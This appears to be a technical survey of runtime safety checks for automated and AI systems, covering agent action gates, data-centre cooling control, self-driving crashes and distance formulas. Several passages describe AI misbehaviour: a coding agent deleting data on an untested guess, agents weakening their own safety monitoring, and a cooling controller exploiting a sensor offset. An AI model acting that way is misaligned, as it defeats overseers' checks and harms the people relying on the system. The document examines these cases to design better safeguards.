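Yang's system goes further and turns some of the judge's verdicts into new fixed rules, so it consults the model less often. In a simulation, the share of actions that went to the model fell from 50% to 44%. A rule written by a model and adopted automatically isn't a fixed override in the usual sense, even if it runs as ordinary code, because a mistaken verdict can become a permanent rule without anyone reading it. Handschuh and colleagues' catalogue has a stricter process, in which software checks each rule a model drafts and then a person decides whether to adopt it.

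### Checking before and checking after

A check before an action has to predict what the action will do, while a check afterwards can look at what it did. In a sequence of actions, one check can often do both jobs. Suppose an agent is moving a database to a new volume in three steps:

1. Copy the data to the new volume.
2. Switch the application over to the copy.
3. Delete the old volume.

Before step 2, the gate can compare the number of records in the copy with the number in the original. This shows whether step 1 worked, so a separate check after step 1 would add little. Before step 3, the gate can confirm that the application is using the copy. If either check fails, the old volume is still there and no data has been lost.

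A check before the next action can replace a check after the previous one if there is a next action, the check examines the previous action's results, and those results can still be reversed. Step 3 is the final action, so no later check will examine its result. The deletion also can't be reversed, so if the agent deletes the wrong volume, a check afterwards can only report the loss. The check before a final, irreversible step therefore has to be right the first time, and it makes sense to put the most effort into it, including a person's approval if possible.

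The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A check before the request ran could have tested that guess. After it ran, only a backup could restore what had been deleted.

Railway's 48-hour delay deals with this by making the last step reversible. A request now only schedules the deletion, which takes effect two days later. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon and its customers were feeling the effects by Saturday morning, so that delay would have been long enough, though it might not be for data that people use once a month. A delay also doesn't suit every action, since a customer owed a refund or a colleague waiting for an urgent email may not want to wait two days.

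Facts can also change between the check and the action. If two refund requests for the same order arrive together, both may pass the check because the shop hasn't paid a refund yet, and the shop then pays twice. Handschuh and colleagues' rule engine identifies each request by its name and subject and carries it out at most once in a run, so a second "refund, order 4417" in the same run would do nothing. For requests in separate runs, the shop would have to check and record the refund in a single operation that nothing else can interrupt.

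### Who can change the rules

These gates all depend on the agent being unable to tamper with them. In RouteBR, engineers own the rules and the model has no direct connection to the services that carry out actions. Hossain and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can modify the safety rules, and Yang excludes attackers who have compromised the checking software. These assumptions are reasonable for an experiment, but in practice someone has to make sure they hold.

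A system that acts should not be able to edit the checks on its actions, whatever form they take. Preventing this takes some deliberate work for a coding agent, because editing files is its job and it often runs with the same permissions as the developer who started it. If the rules for approving or refusing its actions are in one of those files, the agent may be able to change them, and might do so if a rule gets in the way of its task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

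## Google's data-centre cooling: two sets of limits on every command

Blocking a command is riskier in a data centre's cooling system than in a coding agent. A check can block a coding agent's deletion and leave everything as it was, but servers keep producing heat whether or not the cooling settings change.

In a typical data centre, chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers (which lose heat by evaporation) produce cold water, and pumps send it to units that blow cooled air past the servers. The control system chooses how many of these machines to run and sets a target, or *setpoint*, for each temperature and flow. These choices affect each other. If the towers work harder, they use more electricity but the chillers use less, and the best balance depends on the weather and on how busy the servers are. Conventional control systems follow hand-written rules, but Evans and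 Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*, argued that engineers can't write rules for every operating scenario.

DeepMind's system at Google at first only recommended settings. One group of neural networks predicted the site's energy efficiency, and two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits. The operators told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so by 2018 the software was sending commands directly to the equipment.

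### One five-minute cycle

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions it has low confidence in and actions that break a list of safety limits written by the operators. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.
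4. It sends that action to the data centre.
5. The local control system tests the action against its own limits, and only then changes the equipment.

Suppose the water going to the server floor must be no warmer than 20°C, and both the cloud software and the local system check against that limit. The table shows what the two checks do in four situations.

| Situation | Command that arrives | Cloud check | Local check |
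| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything works | 19°C | Passes it | Passes it |
| A bug makes the cloud software skip its check | 23°C | Doesn't run | Blocks it |
| A fault on the way turns 19 into 29 | 29°C | Passed 19°C | Blocks it |
| New servers need 18°C, but nobody has updated either limit | 19°C | Passes it | Passes it |

The local check helps in the second and third rows because it runs on a different computer and tests the command that arrived. It doesn't help in the last row, where both checks use the same wrong number. A thermometer among the servers might reveal this error if its own alarm threshold is right, because it measures the result of the command.

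A slow network link can deliver commands that are out of date. A command of 19°C may be an hour old when it arrives, and the servers may have become much busier since. It would still pass a fixed limit of 20°C, so the local system would also need to check the command's age. If the link fails completely, something on site has to take over the cooling. Gamble and Gao list constant communication between the cloud and the site and backup conventional rules among their safeguards, but they don't explain how long the site waits before switching to those rules.

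### Uncertainty estimates and fallback

Google hasn't published the formula behind its confidence test. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives one for a similar algorithm, which DeepMind and Google tried in commercial buildings with the equipment company Trane. The researchers trained ten neural networks on the same data, with different random starting weights. For each possible action, the software calculates the networks' average prediction, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much they disagree. It keeps the action only if μ + σ is within the limit.

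Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45°F (about 7°C) and the networks predict an average of 44.6°F. If σ is 0.3, the sum is 44.9 and the action stays in consideration. If σ is 0.6, the sum is 45.2 and the software discards the action. This margin is fairly thin, because even if σ captured the full prediction error and the errors followed a bell curve, an action whose sum equalled the limit would break it about one time in six. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction, which keeps σ small and lets the action pass the test.

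Several of Google's other safeguards therefore deal with what happens after a command takes effect. The system continuously monitors whether the AI is breaking a safety limit and, if so, automatically switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. It switches gradually to avoid sudden changes to the equipment. Operators can also return the plant from AI control to the conventional rules at any time, and human commands always take priority over the AI's.

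The conventional rules play roughly the same role as the baseline controller in the Simplex architecture, but there is no published proof that they can bring the plant back from any state it might reach. Their long record of running such plants is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a proof. In the commercial trial, they too sometimes broke the stated limits, partly because some of those limits were too tight.

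### The trial in commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues tested their system on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In each three-month test, the AI and the conventional rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. Under the AI, energy use was about 9% lower at the university and 13% lower at the other building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats these as two field experiments, not as evidence of a broad rollout.

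The system had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 limits on the resulting measurements. The software could easily enforce a limit on a command, such as "set this chiller no higher than 42°F", by dropping every candidate that broke it. For a limit on a measurement, such as "the water in the main pipe must stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes", the threshold was fixed, but the software had to use a learned model to predict whether an action would exceed it. Luo and colleagues therefore guaranteed only the limits on commands, and the facilities tolerated small violations of the others. The building's own control system also ran safety checks on each command and could alter it before passing it on.

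Ordinary accuracy tests missed a flaw in the learned predictions. The conventional rules had used nearly the same settings for months, so a model trained on records from that time could predict the plant's behaviour well while ignoring the settings. Such a model is useless for deciding whether a new setting would break a limit. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected. They then chose the model's inputs more carefully and trained it only on data from periods when the AI was in control.

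The researchers went back to hand-written rules for choosing how many chillers to run, and the AI chose the other settings. A chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so choosing the number meant planning two hours ahead, but the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

The limits were hard to get right. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every limit precisely. One temperature limit was a nested formula with six other quantities, some of which could change over time, so it was too long to check at a glance. Some sensors also used different units from the limits. If a sensor reports 20°C and the software compares that number with a maximum of 45°F, the reading passes even though the water is at 68°F.

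Luo and colleagues also describe a case where the AI worked around a sensor error. The 45°F limit applied to a sensor in the main pipe, but the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher. A chiller set to 45°F therefore produced water that the pipe sensor read as 43°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading up to 45°F. The researchers count this as an improvement, which it is if the pipe sensor was accurate. But if the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was at 47°F and over the limit, while every check on the pipe sensor passed. Software that saves energy by running close to a limit will tend to use up any false margin created by a faulty sensor. Comparing the two sensors would at least have revealed the disagreement.

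### What the limits cost in savings

Gamble and Gao reported that Google's average saving rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. These figures compare electricity used per unit of cooling with the site's own past performance, so changes in equipment or weather could account for part of the improvement. The alternate-day trial is better evidence, although its savings are smaller. Evans and Gao reported a 40% saving in total cooling energy, which is a different measure, so comparing it with the 30% doesn't show that direct control saved less than recommendations did.

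Google accepted smaller energy savings for the sake of safety by deliberately limiting the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao don't estimate how much energy saving was given up.

A related Google project gives a rough idea of how much extra freedom can save. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) used software to control the fans and water valves on a server floor. When the software kept to the old controllers' temperature targets, its running cost was 94% of the old controllers' cost. When it controlled the air temperature beside the servers directly and could run slightly warmer, the cost fell to 90.7%. The extra freedom therefore saved about three more percentage points, though the tests were short and both changes were made at once.

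Some limits add to this cost without improving safety. In the commercial trial, the limits sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action, so control went back to the conventional rules. At other times the limits barred the AI from settings that the conventional rules were using on the same plant. Trane and the researchers then relaxed those limits. Limits that are too tight are easy to overlook because their only symptom is a higher electricity bill. Checking the conventional rules' past commands against the new limits seems an easy way to find them, since each blocked command points to either an unnecessary limit or a mistake in the conventional rules.

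Limits can also make savings possible by making experiments safe. Lazic and colleagues started with a model that had almost no built-in knowledge of the cooling system and trained it by changing fans and valves at random on a working server floor. Fixed rules kept each control within a safe range and capped the size of each change. If a fan's upper limit was 80% and a random step would have taken it to 82%, the software set it to 80%. Three hours of this produced a better model than a week of records from the old controllers.

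### Published work in 2025 and 2026

Google doesn't seem to have published a newer, equally detailed account of its safeguards. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, and warns that reported savings may be of little use for predicting what operators would save at their own sites.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent trial, which took a different approach to safety. A learned controller ran in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024 and made the air-cooling units 14–21% more efficient. The air beside the servers stayed below the 25°C limit throughout more than 2,000 hours of operation.

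Their system writes its commands directly to the cooling units, and their description mentions no separate check in between. The temperature limit is instead part of the training. For each sensor, the controller's score falls in proportion to ln(1 + e^(T − L)), where T is the temperature and L is the limit. This term is 0.31 at one degree below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above it. The penalty rises smoothly through the limit, and in principle a large enough energy saving could outweigh it, whereas a fixed override would block the action however much energy it saved.

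The 2,000 hours without a violation are encouraging, but by the formula for failure-free tests they are still compatible with a true rate of one violation every 670 hours, or about 13 a year. Zhan and colleagues also compared several learned controllers on a small test system with 22 servers. Two of the others used little energy but did badly at keeping the temperature below the limit, which is a good reason to add a check that doesn't depend on successful training.

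The data centre's operator imposed one firm limit from outside, on how many cooling units the AI could control. At first the AI controlled only four of the ten or eleven units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the rest. After that worked, the operator allowed it six and eventually all of them. The restriction limited how much harm a bad command could do, and efficiency improved as the AI gained control of more units.

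Most research in this field hasn't reached that stage. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of control methods, mostly from their abstracts. Eighteen had tested their method only in simulation, and five had tested it on physical hardware or in a working facility. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a joint trial, due to start in July 2026, of software that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling to match.

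## Self-driving cars: two crashes and a formula for safe distance

Google's cooling software chooses an action every five minutes, but a check on driving software has to act almost at once, because a car at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second. Braking hard for no reason is also dangerous, because the car behind may not stop in time. Engineers have tried to balance these risks with fixed delays, thresholds and special manoeuvres. Some of those fixed rules made the outcome worse in two of the best-documented crashes of self-driving cars.

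### Tempe: factory braking that Uber had switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's records. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

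| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane |
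| 1.5 | 44 mph | Reclassified her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer around, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the delay, sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Handed over control when the supervisor turned the wheel |

The sensors reported no faults. The software failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so none of its predictions put her in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its supervisors to watch for them.

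Fixed rules governed what happened next:

1. If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software declared an emergency.
2. It then suppressed braking for one second, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or the supervisor took over. It gave the supervisor no alarm at this point.
3. If the hazard remained after that second, and braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, the software braked.
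4. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually.

Under the first rule, an emergency already required more braking than the software was allowed to use. A second later the car would be much closer to the hazard, so the third rule could help only if the hazard had moved or the software had found a way around it. Based on the recorded speeds, the Uber car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the delay began. Stopping in that distance required about 8.4 m/s², over the software's limit but slightly under the 9 m/s² that police calculated the car could achieve on that road. When the delay ended, about 3.5 m remained, and stopping would have required about 46 m/s².

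Removing the delay alone would not have made much difference. Rough estimates from the recorded speeds suggest the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph with the 5 m/s³ limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, and the same 7 m/s² ceiling, they suggest an impact speed of a little over 20 mph. The software was also programmed not to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe, so it left most of its braking unused when a collision had become unavoidable.

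Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the Uber car, though NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed hard braking. NTSB accepts that a brief delay may make technical sense in an experimental system. It objects that Uber combined the delay with a design that would not brake just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on a person to compensate.

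That person was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But people are very poor at monitoring automation, and they get worse as it fails less often. Five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

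The Volvo came from the factory with another safeguard, a forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set both to turn off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons: their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

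Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which Volvo's system was supposed to handle pedestrians. However, an independent British laboratory, Thatcham Research, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. The factory system's braking would very probably have saved the woman's life or at least greatly reduced the force of the impact.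 The system's warning might have helped too, since it would have sounded more than two seconds before Uber's alarm.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the supervisor's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its supervisors and a lack of measures against their complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. Separately, the NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection.

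Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's braking active. It had resolved both technical objections by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on which system should take priority. The software now kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked in an emergency without the delay, even when braking could only soften the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

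The company reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This is encouraging, but at that point it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where false alarms are probably rarer and less dangerous than at 45 mph. It had also put a second employee back in each car.

### San Francisco: a pull-over after a misread impact

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted version of the analysis with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) cautions that the filed version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman,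 2024) merged the published timelines and reached harsher conclusions.

The woman had walked across the taxi's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph, and the impact threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the software had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in the lane. It requested braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Koopman concludes, correctly, that an immediate response would have prevented the collision, but that would have left the software no time to recognise what had happened.

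Koopman's argument about the preceding seconds is stronger. The taxi's software was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the taxi's own path. Koopman says that a pedestrian stranded in traffic, or a nearby vehicle hitting her, could have served as a red flag. If the taxi had started braking within two seconds of the Nissan's collision, it would have met Exponent's deadline. But Exponent says the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to that collision. The unredacted text doesn't explain how this fits with the 0.78-second figure, though the redacted parts may.

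The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how serious it was and chose a programmed response. In the more serious cases the taxi made an emergency stop. In others it pulled over to the outermost lane to get out of the traffic. According to Cruise's filing, the choice went wrong as follows:

| Information | What the software used | What was true |
| --- | --- | --- |
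| Type of object | Not a motor vehicle, so treated as a person | Pedestrian |
| Place of impact | Side of the taxi | Front of the taxi |
| Taxi's position | Not yet in the outermost lane | Already in the outermost lane |

The software could no longer identify the object, but this did no harm here, because a cautious rule treated anything other than a motor vehicle or a large object as a person. The second error was the place of impact, which the software took from the last tracked position. The woman was on the ground with only a raised leg visible to the taxi's lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light), so the software wrongly placed her beside the taxi. The third error was a mislabelled lane edge on the map. If either the place of impact or the map had been right, the taxi would apparently have stayed where it was.

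The designers had chosen a safe default for cases where the software couldn't tell what an object was, but apparently had not chosen one for cases where the object's position was unclear. A rule could require the software to treat any impact with a possible person as frontal unless the sensors clearly showed otherwise. This would sometimes leave a taxi blocking a lane after a minor scrape, which seems a small drawback.

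The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but this was too late because it was already pulling over. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

A much simpler check, which compared the rotation of the wheels, stopped the taxi. The woman's body interfered with the wheels, and when the software found that the left rear wheel no longer matched the others, it put the car into a fault state. Without this check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check used direct measurements from the wheels and didn't depend on the mistaken position, though it had nothing to do with pedestrians. Exponent calls the resulting stop immediate, while Koopman points out that this fault state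 slows the car gradually. The taxi took another three seconds to stop.

Cruise designed the pull-over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite its name, the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Moving out of traffic is often sensible, and Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by obstructing roads and emergency crews. But after hitting someone, a car should be very sure that the person isn't underneath before it moves. Koopman argues that, at the least, remote staff should have had to approve any further movement. Such a rule would fail closed, so the taxi would stay where it was if the connection dropped.

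NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, says Cruise filed a recall in November 2023 covering software in 950 vehicles. Cruise told the regulator that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise says it has updated the software to fix the underlying problems. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October, partly because the company had not told officials at their first meeting that a car had dragged a pedestrian.

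Volvo's braking system had its own way of detecting the pedestrian in Tempe, but a second copy of Cruise's pull-over rule would have had the same faults as the first.

### A formula for the minimum safe distance

Uber's one-second delay and its braking limits were engineering judgements. Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, tried to derive its safety rules from the physics of braking. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, first appeared in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The best-known part gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

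d_min = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max), or zero if this is negative.

The symbols mean the following:

- d_min is the minimum distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- t is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time.
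- b_min is the weakest braking the rear car will apply after it responds.
- b_max is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The formula assumes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its stopping distance from the higher speed it has reached, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the obstacle is stationary and the response time is zero, only v_r²/(2·b_min) remains, which is the stopping test for the car approaching a wall.

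Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Before braking, the rear car covers 10 + 0.375 m, or about 10.4 m, and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 21.5²/8, or about 57.8 m, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* shows that comparing the two stopping points is enough to rule out an earlier collision. In this worst case, once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and no other moment needs checking.

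If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must carry out a set response, in this case braking at b_min or harder once the response time is over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of the model, including the case where two cars approach each other in the same lane. They would then need a gap equal to the sum of their stopping distances, which is about 136 m with the numbers above and both cars braking at 4 m/s².

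*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that the model aims to ensure that a car will not cause an accident, though it may still be in one. For example, a car that keeps its distance can still be hit from behind. If a collision happens, the model assigns responsibility to whoever failed to make the required response. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) states that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules.

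#### How much the assumptions matter

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed response time, acceleration and braking values. Each row of the table below changes one thing about the 20 m/s example.

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² | 62 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 63 m |
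| A slippery road halves both braking values | 76 m |

Suppose a self-driving car keeps a 43 m gap because its software assumes it can brake at 4 m/s², but its worn tyres allow only 3 m/s². If the car in front brakes as hard as it can, the self-driving car will hit it at about 11 m/s (24 mph), even though the software followed the formula.

There is also pressure to choose optimistic values. With cars 5 m long, a 43 m gap lets about 1,500 cars per hour through a lane at 20 m/s, while a 24 m gap lets through about 2,500. A long gap also invites other drivers to cut in, which makes the distance unsafe again and forces the car to slow down. Cautious values therefore cost something every day, while optimistic ones cost nothing until somebody brakes very hard. An operator could reduce the conflict by measuring tyre grip and braking performance and updating b_min, instead of using one figure for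 all conditions. (Readers should also check which car each value belongs to: *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) describes a as the front car's acceleration, although its formula correctly applies it to the rear car.)

The formula also depends on perception. If the software measures the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 15, the formula gives a safe gap of 43 m when it should be 54. If the software doesn't detect the car ahead, it has no distance to compare with the safe gap.

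Tempe was harder still, because the software had detected something there. For a stationary obstacle in the lane, the example values give a minimum safe distance of about 68 m at the Uber car's speed. The sensors first detected the woman well beyond that, at about 107 m. But the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane, so a rule about distances within the lane would not have made it brake. The model has a separate rule for sideways distance, which depends on the other road user's sideways speed. Uber's software lost that information each time it reclassified her.

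Another reason the San Francisco crash fits the model poorly is that "worst case" means the worst behaviour within stated limits on acceleration and braking. A pedestrian thrown sideways by another car can easily exceed any reasonable limit on how people move.

### Two complete driving systems in one car

A distance rule can only make a car slow down or keep away from something. If the learned system can't cope with roadworks or an unusual junction, the car needs another system that can drive. Nvidia, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, presented such an arrangement in January 2026. According to the company, an end-to-end learned model does the core driving by turning sensor data into a driving path, while a conventional driving system runs beside it as a safety guardrail. An evaluator decides whether the learned model can confidently handle the current situation. If not,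 the conventional system drives.

This resembles the Simplex architecture, with a whole driving system in place of the simple baseline controller. The fallback can therefore do more than brake. On a motorway, continuing slowly to the next exit may be much safer than stopping in a lane. But a complete driving system is far too large for anyone to read or prove correct as they can a distance formula. Conventional driving systems also commonly use neural networks to recognise objects, so the two systems could make the same mistake about what is on the road.

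Much therefore depends on the evaluator. An evaluator that tests the proposed path against measured distances would catch some of the cases where the learned model is confident but wrong. Switching also needs care, because Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. Finally, there must be a fixed rule for which braking command takes priority, which Uber and Volvo worked out only after the Tempe crash.

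### Checks that cooperate with the learned system

A separate safety layer can be so cautious that people are tempted to switch it off. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this excess caution without weakening the safety guarantee. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a non-learned program checks lidar data for obstacles and stops the car if it finds a dangerous one that the learned system has missed.

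The program's geometric guarantee is that it always detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. This implies a maximum safe speed. If k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, to take invented values, the program always detects an obstacle half a metre high from 40 m away. With a half-second response and braking of 4 m/s², a car can stop within 40 m from 16 m/s, or about 36 mph. For an obstacle only 0.3 m high, the guaranteed range falls to 20 m and the safe speed to about 11 m/s. A person lying in the road, as in San Francisco, is therefore much harder to detect in time than one standing up.

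Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop. In the new design, the safety layer first tells the learned system which limit its plan would break:

1. The learned system proposes an action, and the safety layer checks it.
2. If the action is unsafe, the safety layer sends back the limit and asks for a new plan.
3. The safety layer checks the new plan in the same way.
4. If this plan is unsafe too, the safety layer carries out its own safe action.

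If a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead, for example, the learned system can plan a lane change, whereas Perception Simplex would stop behind the lorry. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe if the check never passes an unsafe action and the safety layer always has a safe action available. The proof considers one state of the car at a time. A real car keeps moving while the learned system replans, so it also needs a strict time limit on replanning, after which the safe action begins.

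Unlike the car's check, RouteBR, the customer-service gate, hides its rules from the model. Revealing the limit is reasonable for a car because the check tests the physical result of the plan. If a new plan keeps a safe distance, it doesn't matter that the planner was aiming to pass the test. But if the check has gaps, a planner that is given the limits might be more likely to find those gaps.

More controversially, the safety layer may also use some of the learned system's output, such as the position of lane markings. Safety certification standards normally prohibit this, because an error in the learned system could then spread to the check. Bansal and colleagues instead map which functions depend on which others, and derive conditions under which the safety layer can use a learned output without weakening the original guarantee. In their main example, lane detection may use the same sensors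 as obstacle detection, but neither function uses the other's results. They report that this two-way exchange improves performance over the one-way design.

Knowing where the lane is helps a safety layer avoid stopping for a car parked beside it. But if the lane markings are wrong by a metre, the safety layer could also ignore an obstacle in the car's path. The car's planner already depends on those markings, so a serious lane error would endanger the car anyway. Even so, lane errors and obstacle errors can combine. In San Francisco, the dragging followed from a mislabelled lane edge together with an error in the pedestrian's location.

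*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) covers what a check should look for besides collisions. A simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. The researchers introduced faulty commands that broke these requirements without necessarily causing a crash, and ran each method 108 times.

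| Check | Faults detected | Journeys completed successfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex-style collision check | 0% | 44% |
| Journey rules, current state only | 41% | 44% |
| Collision and journey rules, predicted ahead | 59% | 73% |

The collision check detected none of these faults because it doesn't test for them. The check in the third row detected 41% of the faults, yet no more journeys succeeded than with no check. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often intervened after the journey had gone badly off course. The last method predicts several steps ahead and replaces a command before the car carries it out. It also reduced the share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%.

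The faults were of the same three kinds that the successful method tests for, so 73% is probably optimistic for unplanned faults. The planner in the main experiment also followed hand-written rules, and only a small additional trial used a learned driver. Even so, a car can do harm without coming close to a collision, for example by driving smoothly into a closed street or the scene of a fire, and a formula for following distance would not stop it.

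## The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance

When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. This fixed override is a manoeuvre because a jet has to keep flying, whereas a self-driving car can usually end an emergency by stopping. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, and it entered service in late 2014. The company's page *Auto GCAS* says that ground collisions account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

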